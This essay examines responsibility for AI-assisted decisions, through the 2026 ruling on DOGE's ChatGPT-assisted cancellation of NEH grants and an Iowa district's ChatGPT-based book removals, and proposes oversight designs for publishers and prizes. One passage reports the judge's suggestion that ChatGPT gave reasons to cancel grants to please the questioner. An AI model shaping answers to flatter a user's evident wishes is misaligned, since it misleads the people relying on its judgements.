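A publisher learns little about its editors' judgement from how often they overrule an AI tool. Suppose two editors separately review the same 1,000 verdicts, 150 of which are wrong, and each overrules 100. If one corrects 90 mistakes and overturns ten correct verdicts, 70 verdicts end up wrong. If the other corrects 15 mistakes and overturns 85 correct verdicts, 220 end up wrong, more than if the editor had accepted them all.

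## Who is responsible for the verdict

If an AI tool wrongly rejects a manuscript, the writer might blame the company that made the tool, the editor who relied on it or the publisher that bought it. On 7 May 2026 a US court ruled on a similar question about public money. Officials had used ChatGPT to help choose humanities grants to cancel, and when the recipients sued, the government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for the classification of the grants.

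The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon found the cancellations unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how they happened.

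### The normal route to a grant

Panels of experts normally assess each application to the NEH, and its staff then make recommendations. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the NEH's chair and 26 private citizens, then reviews the application and advises the chair, who makes the final decision. With narrow exceptions, the law forbids the chair to decide before hearing from the council. Chairs have followed its advice more than 90% of the time.

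The NEH very rarely cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and his examples involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

### One question for every grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

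In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit Trump had created to cut spending, took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had never assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a yes or no followed by an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

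These are three of the projects that ChatGPT connected to DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house, the oldest building in Albany, New York | It involved "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of the period |
| Publishing all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
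| Designing a whaling museum's display around a whale skeleton | It would "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |

The wording of the question probably caused many of these answers. "At all" meant that even the slightest connection counted, and the whaling museum's description happened to contain the word "inclusive". A limit of 120 characters, about 20 words, also left no room to weigh one part of a project against another.

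McMahon suggests another cause, which is that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. Asking whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI would show whether ChatGPT was just agreeing with the questioner.

### What the officials delegated

Fox asked ChatGPT about the subject of each project, not its merit. An excellent edition of Roman laws and a careless one would have had similar descriptions and got the same answer. The government later told the court that the cancellations served "merit", but McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of different projects. The expert panels had made that comparison, but nobody at DOGE read the material the panels had used.

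Even the question about subject had little effect on the outcome. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40, so it cancelled roughly 97% of the grants it considered. About 1,057 of the cancelled grants had a DEI label. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be kept, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to end one. A no seldom saved a grant, since DOGE also cancelled around 420 without the label.

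The case is a poor example of automation bias because Fox and Cavanaugh had hardly any information of their own to set against ChatGPT's answers, and they wanted to cancel grants before it answered anything. On the day they first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years and noted that the unspent money could "presumably be clawed back". Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was asking it for reasons to support a decision he already favoured.

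Inattention may still have contributed. Nothing suggests that the administration disliked Roman law, and an official who had read ChatGPT's reason for flagging that project might have removed it from the list. DOGE kept some historical projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

The letter that McMahon reproduces gives every recipient the same explanation, that the NEH was moving its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It does not mention DEI or AI, or include ChatGPT's reasons, which appeared in the spreadsheets that Fox sent to the head of the NEH.

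### The acting chairman

Michael McDonald was the NEH's acting chairman, so by law he had the final decision about its grants. Nobody told him that the reasons in Fox's spreadsheet came from ChatGPT. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

He did notice that some of the reasons were bad. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

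DOGE then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from email addresses outside the NEH. McDonald's only part was to let DOGE use his name. The day before his email, Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked whether he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh admitted in testimony that the White House had applied no such pressure, and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

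McDonald was involved in the cancellations. He testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", and his own staff had rated the grants to find candidates for cancellation. He also claimed in court that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

### "Chosen instrument"

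The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had classified grants by the viewpoint they expressed, it was ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists. The lawyers could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared their argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of AI-invented cases and blames the AI.

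Fox's testimony also contradicted his lawyers' argument that the classifications were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. Asked under oath whether he agreed, Fox said yes, because "It's focused on a singular race."

The ruling also excludes what might have been a better defence, that the strangest classifications, such as the one that led officials to cancel the restoration of a Dutch house, show no hostility to any viewpoint. In McMahon's view, the deciding fact is that officials cancelled a grant because they thought it expressed a disfavoured view, even if they were mistaken.

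Her answer about ChatGPT seems right well beyond this case. If an official had given an intern the same spreadsheet and question and copied the intern's answers, nobody would think the intern had cancelled the grants. But the ruling applies the US Constitution, which limits what governments do, so it doesn't make a private publisher liable for rejecting a novel on an AI's advice.

### The grounds of the ruling and the appeal

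McMahon found three violations of the law:

- Congress had never given DOGE any power over NEH grants.
- The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials chose grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose what to cancel.

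For the third, she compares two projects about veterans. ChatGPT's answer was yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war, because that one "focuses on veterans".

The government argued that it does not have to fund every kind of speech. McMahon accepted the principle and said that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, so DOGE had cancelled grants for subjects that Congress wanted funded.

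The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments* reports that the judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and told it to notify every affected recipient in writing. The ruling does not order the government to pay the grant money, which might require a separate case in another court.

Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies, appealed in August 2025 against McMahon's dismissal of claims about the NEH's programme closures and staff cuts. In September 2025 the appeals court refused to speed up the case. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the 2026 ruling.

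If it does, its best argument may be about which court should hear such cases. The Supreme Court issued two emergency orders in 2025 suggesting that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon held that those orders do not cover claims under the Constitution. A higher court could disagree with her about that without deciding who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

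### Nineteen library books in Iowa

Two years earlier, a school district in Mason City, Iowa, had used ChatGPT in a similar way but defended itself very differently. A 2023 state law required schools to remove library books that described or depicted a sex act. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, listed books that people often challenged for sexual content and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained such a description or depiction. The district removed 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and put them in storage while it waited for clearer guidance from the state.

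Exman said that reading every book was not feasible and that the district wanted a "defensible process". She did not claim that ChatGPT had made the decision.

| | NEH grants | Mason City books |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the removals | The administration | The state legislature |
| Question for ChatGPT | Whether a project related "at all" to DEI | Whether a book described or depicted a sex act |
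| Material it received | A short description | The question about a named book |
| Effect of a "no" | DOGE usually cancelled the grant anyway | The book stayed |
| Defence | The classification was ChatGPT's | Nobody had time to read every book |

Exman's question was much better than Fox's because it used the law's own test, and whether a book contains a passage of that kind is a matter of fact. But ChatGPT did not have the text of the books and answered from what it had learned in training. When the magazine Popular Science asked it a similar question about the same 19 books, it put only four in the category for explicit or sexual content. The different wording could explain some of the gap, but the result is a good reason to check the answers.

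Checking need not have taken long. Confirming a "yes" requires finding only one passage, and librarians or teachers had probably read many of these books already. Even reading all 19 in full, at eight hours each, would take one person 152 hours, or about four working weeks. Lack of time was a good reason to use a tool for the first search, but a weak reason to remove *Beloved* without opening it.

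ChatGPT also had more influence in Mason City than at the NEH, because the school district kept a book on the shelf if ChatGPT answered no. The district delegated the verdict on each book to ChatGPT.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He held that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose to act otherwise. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do. A learning machine changes with its experience, so neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict or control its behaviour. It would then be unfair to blame them for harm the machine causes, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap.

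The NEH case seems to fit at first. Neither Fox nor OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would connect Roman law with DEI. Fox didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI, and there was no definition for ChatGPT to misapply.

But ChatGPT's answers harmed nobody until someone acted on them. Fox could read each answer in a few seconds and was free to ignore it, so he met both of Matthias's conditions for responsibility when he put the grant on the list. He didn't know which definition of DEI ChatGPT applied, but that does not excuse him, because he could have given one in the question. The same is true of Exman, who could have opened the books.

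A gap in responsibility is more plausible when no person sees the verdict before it takes effect. Suppose a publisher lets a tool accept or reject 1,000 manuscripts overnight, and it rejects an excellent novel for reasons that nobody can work out. The editor could not have foreseen that particular mistake. But if the editor knew from tests that the tool made mistakes, they could have foreseen that it would reject some good novels, and they chose to use it anyway.

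That seems enough to make the publisher answerable, meaning that it owes the writer an explanation and perhaps a second reading, but it may not be enough to make the publisher blameworthy. A publisher that tested a tool carefully and used it sensibly has done little wrong, like a careful editor who misjudges a novel. Matthias may therefore be right that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a machine's mistake, but someone may still have to put it right.

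### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for people who had little control over an automated system but absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the system at the expense of the person nearest to it. After the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, one of her examples, much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

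McDonald's position resembles this in some ways. Every letter had his name on it and gave his email address for urgent questions. Any recipient would have blamed him for a decision that Fox and Cavanaugh had made with a tool he didn't know about.

But McDonald had weeks to object, while the pilots had a few minutes, and he could have refused to lend his name to the letters. He was also overruled by other officials, not a machine, so blaming him would mainly have protected those officials. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". It didn't protect DOGE for long, since two senior NEH officials told recipients that DOGE had cancelled their grants.

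Exman fits the idea better in one respect, because much of the public anger fell on her even though she had no control over the law, which set the test and the consequences. She described this in a New York Times essay, *This Summer, I Became the Book-Banning Monster of Iowa*. However, she chose to use ChatGPT, so she could fairly be criticised for the method.

The same thing could happen to a publisher's junior reader who has two minutes to confirm each of a tool's rejections. If the publisher rejects a book that later wins a prize, the reader's initials will be on the form. Blaming the reader would be unfair, because two minutes is too short to find out that the tool was wrong.

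### Signing a verdict and making it

One way to tell who reached a verdict is to ask whose disagreement would have changed it. McDonald disagreed about some grants, and DOGE cancelled them anyway. He could keep the letters from appearing legally authorized by withholding his name, but he could not save a grant. Fox could have moved a grant to the other list if he had disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

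By this test, Exman both signed and made the decision to rely on ChatGPT. It is less clear that she made the verdict on each book, since ChatGPT's answer settled it. She was still responsible for those verdicts, because she set up the process and could have overruled any of them.

Signing a verdict carries some responsibility, even for someone who did not make it. Recipients of the NEH letters had reason to believe that McDonald, the official legally in charge, had considered their grants. A peer reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's review also signs a verdict without making it, and has less excuse than McDonald because nobody overruled the reviewer.

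Outsiders can rarely apply this test without seeing internal records. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the grants were chosen. McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, and it handed over about 3,700 more, including the first evidence of Fox's question.

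## Keeping human judgement meaningful

A prize can announce that its jury makes every decision even if the jurors do little more than confirm an AI's scores. A human judgement is meaningful only if somebody bases it on the work itself, is able and free to overrule the AI, and answers for the result. Organisers can break this definition into six conditions and check each one.

| Condition | What to check | Example of failure |
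|---|---|---|
| The person has read or seen the work | Which files they opened and how far they got | An editor reads only an AI's two-page summary |
| They are competent | Their experience with this kind of work | A crime editor confirms scores for poetry |
| They have time | Working hours divided by the number of works | A reader has two minutes for a 300-page manuscript |
| They form a view before or apart from the machine's | Whether they recorded a verdict before seeing the AI's | The score appears above the first page |
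| They can overrule the machine without penalty | What happened to people who did | Agreeing takes one click, but disagreeing takes a form and a meeting |
| They give reasons | Whether the reasons mention particular parts of the work | Every rejection has the same sentence |

Time is the easiest to check. A reader with 40 hours for 400 manuscripts has six minutes for each, whatever the publisher's policy is. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, observes in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee algorithms are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

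Competence is harder to check in matters of taste than in history, because good readers disagree. A publisher could at least compare a reader's past choices with those of the editors it trusts with that kind of book.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a shorter list for AI systems in general. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to pay attention) and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to prevent the harm. In one of their examples, an AI tool recommends university applicants, and it might be enough if the overseer can disregard its recommendations and report problems to its supplier.

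The six conditions leave out intentions, which is an important gap. An official who wants to cancel a grant before reading about it could have plenty of time, expertise and authority and still use the review to find excuses. Organisers can't observe intentions directly, but they can keep people with a stake in the result off the panel. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could also make good intentions more likely.

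### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person present is not enough for such control, since that person's whole job might be to press a button when a light comes on. It proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing.

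Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies, but it did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A manuscript tool could fail in the same way if it gave high scores to neatly formatted files because agents format their clients' work neatly. To test for this, an editor could change the formatting of a good novel and then, separately, replace its dialogue with clichés, and only the second change should lower the score.

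Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one who makes the final decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, when a junior reader has too little time to check rejections, responsibility for the mistakes traces back to the manager who set the time limit.

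The six conditions help satisfy both of these. Reasons show what a verdict was based on, and the power to overrule lets a reader's reasons change the result. Competence, time and first-hand reading give the reader the understanding that tracing requires.

But the two accounts differ, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to take part in every decision. A publisher that tested its tool thoroughly and understood its mistakes might have meaningful control over screening even if nobody opened most of the manuscripts, but no person would have judged the unopened ones. A prize that promises writers a human reader has to provide human judgement as well as control.

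Having no meaningful choice can also change how overseers see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) found, in an experiment involving a drone crash, that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. A reader whose verdicts on novels never change anything may likewise come to feel less knowledgeable and less connected to the rejections.

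### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must make it possible for overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
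- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system

Several of the six conditions have counterparts in the Act. Article 14 includes the power to override, and another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't require overseers to form their own view first. It also doesn't require a second person's opinion, except for certain biometric identifications, which two people must normally verify separately.

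Making people aware of automation bias may achieve little. In the flight-simulator experiments, telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions made no difference to their errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A publisher that gives its readers too many manuscripts creates part of that context, and the company that sold it the tool has little control over the readers' workload.

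The duties don't apply yet. The amended *Article 113* moves the date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The recitals of the amending law, in the Council of the European Union's text, mention delays in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply.

### Why most prizes fall outside it

Most literary and artistic judging will probably remain outside these rules even then. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that Annex III is an exhaustive list. It covers certain uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Judging novels, paintings or prize entries is not one of them. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so details could change.

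Employment is the area closest to publishing, because it includes access to self-employment, and most writers and artists are self-employed. A platform that ranks freelancers for customers is high-risk under the draft. A tool that evaluates proposals is not, as long as it doesn't in practice evaluate or select the people who made them. By analogy, the rules should not cover scoring a manuscript, but they might cover scoring a novelist on age, sales record and followers. The distinction is less clear for an illustrator whose portfolio is also a job application.

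Whether an AI scoring system is high-risk can depend more on how the score is used than on the work being scored. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a system is high-risk if it proposes a mark for a student's short story and that mark counts towards the final degree result. A system that scores the same story for a prize probably isn't. A university that used AI scores of research papers to decide promotions could also come under the employment rules.

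The draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting files, are exempt, but a tool that ranks job applicants does more than that.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations can make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person gives explicit consent. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

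A rejection from a short-story prize is probably not significant enough. A novelist who lives on publishers' advances would have a better argument about a rejected book, though the outcome is uncertain.

An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" by having someone approve every result. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this. Their guidance is that the human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A publisher whose editors nearly always followed a tool's score might therefore have trouble arguing that people made the decisions, provided the effects on writers were serious enough.

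### Green's case against oversight rules

Even a well-written oversight rule may do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and argues:

1. The policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. So the policies make bad algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.

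On this view, a human reviewer gives everyone a false sense of security. Agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong they can blame the reviewer. For example, Trilogy's manuscript tool includes a note warning editors not to rely on the scores alone. The note gives the company a defence if an editor relies on them too much, but it does not improve the scores.

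Sterz and colleagues note the irony that companies often introduce AI because they think it will do better than imperfect human experts, and then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review both the justification and the evidence. Prize organisers could similarly test their tool on past entries, publish the results and ask writers to comment before the next competition opens.

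Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, not uniformly bad. Some operators have caught automated systems' errors, and researchers are learning which designs help. In one design, the machine offers a set of possible answers with a known probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer is accepted automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from every possible answer. The design would suit attribution better than taste, because setting the probability requires examples with known right answers.

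Another reply is that Green's objection applies most strongly to policies that only require a person to be present. A rule that also required time, independence and real power to overrule would be harder to satisfy with a token reviewer. But this only shows what good oversight would involve. Organisations buy screening tools to save time, and most of the six conditions take time, so there will be constant pressure to relax them.

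Green seems right that the institution should have to show that its checks work. How much evidence it needs should depend on what the tool is allowed to do. Using it to reject 4,000 writers without a human reading their work requires much more evidence than using it to suggest a few extra stories to read.

### Judging first and other forms of cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried three versions on people choosing which ingredients to replace in pictured meals. One made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

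Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A publisher that used them might therefore find that its readers dislike them, and that they give less help to the readers who most need it.

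The task was also much quicker than reading fiction. Waiting 30 seconds for a suggestion could make someone look at a picture again, but it would hardly change how an editor reads a novel. For manuscripts, the most promising version is having editors record a verdict before they see the suggestion, because it requires them to read.

Judging before seeing the AI's verdict also leaves a record of what people thought on their own. A publisher can then count how often the verdict changed their minds and ask other readers whether the changes were improvements. Without that record, nobody can tell whether people who agree with the AI reached the same view independently or copied it.

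Having readers judge first has two drawbacks. As the earlier example of 1,000 manuscripts showed, they may catch more of the AI's mistakes but also overturn more of its correct verdicts. It also saves no reading time, because somebody still has to read each work, so it suits a shortlist better than a slush pile.

### Comments without scores

An AI could also write comments without a score or recommendation, as in the AAAI-26 pilot. Jurors then have no AI score to influence their own, and they can check each comment against the text. If the AI points out that a character dies in chapter three but speaks in chapter nine, a juror can look at both chapters.

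But a comment such as "The dialogue is lifeless" effectively recommends rejection without saying so. In the MIT Solve experiment, written reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI's rejections on matters of opinion, so removing the score but keeping the comments might leave the more persuasive part. However, the experiment did not test comments alone, and its proposals were not literary.

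Prize organisers could limit the problem by asking the AI only for observations with page references and showing these to jurors after each has recorded a view. Requiring page references would lose some useful criticism, since an AI may detect that a story drags without being able to point to one page.

### Using AI only to add works

Suppose human readers choose 500 stories from a pile, and an AI then picks 100 of the rejected ones for them to reread. The AI's mistakes can waste the readers' time but cannot cause a writer to lose a place.

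There is some reason to expect useful additions, since AI reviewers of scientific papers made correct criticisms that the human reviewers had missed. An AI might likewise notice merit in a story that a tired reader abandoned. But if it favours polished and predictable prose, its 100 additions could all be alike.

If the organisers respond to the AI's 100 extra stories by letting readers choose only 400, the additions displace 100 of the readers' choices. To prevent this, the organisers have to fix the number of human choices in advance and find extra time for the AI's additions. They should also hide which stories the AI added, since knowing this could influence the next reader.

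### Reading some of the rejects

If readers look at a random sample of rejected works, organisers can estimate how many good ones they lost. The sample has to be random because readers who saw only the works that scored just below the cut-off could tell whether it was in the right place, but would miss an unusual novel that the tool put at the very bottom.

The audit works only if the readers don't know they are reading rejects. Otherwise, they may judge the stories to be bad because they expect them to be. The audit's main weakness is that good stories are rare among rejects, so a small sample can easily contain none.

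### Lotteries

Judges often can't agree which of two good works is better, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. An AI score would put near-equal works in order, but the order might reflect only the AI's bias towards length or polish. A lottery would also settle the choice, without favouring the same kind of work every time. The Swiss National Science Foundation already lets its panels draw lots between grant applications they can't separate.

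The judges still have to decide which works are near-equal. Suppose that a story's score from a single reader typically varies by 4 points from one reader to another. The average of two readers varies by 4 / √2 ≈ 2.8 points, and the difference between two such averages varies by

√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4 points

A gap of 2 points between two stories therefore means little, but a gap of 12 probably reflects a real difference in how readers see them. If organisers used a lottery for stories 12 points apart as well as for those 2 points apart, they would discard useful information about the stories with the larger gap.

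Lotteries best suit the last few places on a longlist. Choosing the winner by lot would be odd for a prize that claims to honour the best story, and entrants might suspect that the jury hadn't bothered to decide. Before drawing lots, jurors should read all the works involved and explain why they could not choose between them.

### Disclosure and appeal

Competition organisers can state in the entry rules what material the AI will receive, what it will do and whether it can remove an entry. Writers can then decide whether to enter, and critics can ask for evidence that the tool works. But disclosure does not improve the verdict. A vague rule such as "AI may assist our readers" could also cover anything from checking word counts to rejecting 90% of the entries.

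An appeal can correct a mistake if someone rereads the work without seeing the first verdict. If the second reader starts with the AI's score and the first reader's note, the appeal has the same weakness as the original check.

Appeals are practical if few people use them. With 4,500 rejected stories and a 5% appeal rate, there would be 225 appeals, or 75 hours of reading at 20 minutes each. If half the writers appealed, the reading would take 750 hours. A fee would reduce the number of appeals but favour writers with money. Appeals would tend to come from confident writers, so they cannot replace a random sample, which gives every rejected story the same chance of being reviewed.

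It seems reasonable for prize organisers to limit appeals to procedural failures, such as an entry that nobody opened, and to rely on the sample to find errors of taste. A university that uses AI to refuse places or promotions should offer a full review.

### A protocol for 5,000 entries

A short-story prize with 5,000 entries could combine several of these designs. Suppose a full reading takes 20 minutes and a reader can form a first impression of an opening in five minutes.

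The rules explain how AI is used and let writers opt out. Every entry is anonymous. One of 20 first readers reads the opening of each story and, without seeing any AI output, records a decision with a one-sentence reason. Together they choose 500 stories. The AI then picks 100 from the remaining 4,500, and a computer draws 300 at random from the 4,400 left, which include the stories whose writers opted out.

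The organisers mix these 900 stories together. For each story, two people who haven't seen it before read it in full and recommend whether it should go to the jury, without knowing how it reached them. Suppose 60 of the 600 chosen stories go to the jury, along with any good ones from the random sample. The five jurors read them all, record their views separately, and then meet to choose a winner without using AI scores.

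| Stage | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First readers read every opening | 5,000 × 5 minutes | 417 |
| Two people read the first readers' choices | 500 × 2 × 20 minutes | 333 |
| Two people read the AI's additions | 100 × 2 × 20 minutes | 67 |
| Two people read the random sample | 300 × 2 × 20 minutes | 200 |
| Five jurors read the finalists | 60 × 5 × 20 minutes | 100 |
| Total | | 1,117 |

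That is about 13 minutes per entry. Reading every entry once would take 1,667 hours, and reading every entry twice would take 3,333. Each juror would spend 20 hours reading, and each of the 20 other readers would spend about 51 hours. Each story that the sample adds to the finalists takes another hour and 40 minutes.

The sample's purpose is to detect misses, meaning rejected stories that the second readers would have sent to the jury. Each missed story has a 300 in 4,400 chance of being in the sample, or about 6.8%. If there are *m* misses, the chance that the sample contains at least one is roughly

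1 − (1 − 300/4,400)^m

| Missed stories among 4,400 rejects | Miss rate | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1% | 96% |
| 22 | 0.5% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 30% |

A sample of 300 can therefore detect a miss rate of 1% fairly reliably, but could easily overlook a rate of 0.1%.

Even with a 1% miss rate, the prize would lose about 42% of the good stories if 60 reached the jury and 44 did not. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of only 10%, or about seven stories, the organisers would need to sample around 1,530 rejects. Reading each one twice would take about 1,020 hours, nearly as long as the whole protocol. A small prize could not do that every year, but it could combine results from several years if its methods stayed the same.

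If the sample contained three misses, the best estimate would be 44 misses among all the rejects, though the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 125. The organisers should decide beforehand what they would do in that case, such as reading another 300 rejects before the jury meets, so that they are less tempted to ignore an inconvenient result.

The random sample also tests the AI. Suppose that six of the AI's 100 additions reach the jury, compared with three of the 300 rejects chosen at random. The AI's choices would be six times as likely to reach the jury, and finding each successful one would take about 11 hours of reading instead of 67. If the AI's choices did no better than the random ones, the organisers could stop using it without losing anything.

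If the AI chose all 600 stories and there were no first readers, the process would take 700 hours with the same sample and jury, 417 fewer than the full protocol. The extra hours give every writer a human reader. Even in the full protocol, human readers judge only the opening pages of most entries, so a story that begins slowly and ends brilliantly may still lose. The organisers should be open about this limit.

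### Signs that a check has become a formality

An override rate near zero is the most obvious warning sign. If readers have confirmed 200 of a tool's verdicts in a row and tests show that it gets 5% wrong, they have probably let about ten mistakes through. But if the tool gets only 0.5% wrong, there is a 37% chance that all 200 verdicts were right. The override rate is therefore hard to interpret without a separate estimate of how often the tool is wrong. A target for overrides wouldn't help, because it would encourage people to reverse verdicts at random.

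Very short reading times are also suspicious, such as 40 seconds for a 20-minute story. However, an experienced editor may need only a page to reject a hopeless manuscript, and a long recorded time may mean that someone left the file open while doing something else. Comparing how long readers take when they agree and disagree with the AI is more useful. If they spend two minutes when they agree and 15 when they disagree, agreement may have become the easy option. Obvious cases could still explain some of the gap, because they are both quicker to judge and more likely to produce agreement.

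Organisers could also check the reasons readers give, for example by removing the titles from ten sets of comments and asking someone who knows the stories to match each set to its story. If the comments would fit any story, the readers may not have read closely. This test can mislead, since some good readers explain themselves badly and a chatbot can write specific comments for someone who has read nothing.

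The most direct way to test whether readers judge independently of AI scores is to show them some false ones. If 70% of readers pass a group of stories when they see no score, but only 30% do when each story carries a false score of 41, the score is clearly changing their verdicts. Organisers would need to tell readers in advance that such tests happen, and to correct the results before they affect any writer. The warning may make readers more careful than usual, so the test could overstate how independently they normally judge.
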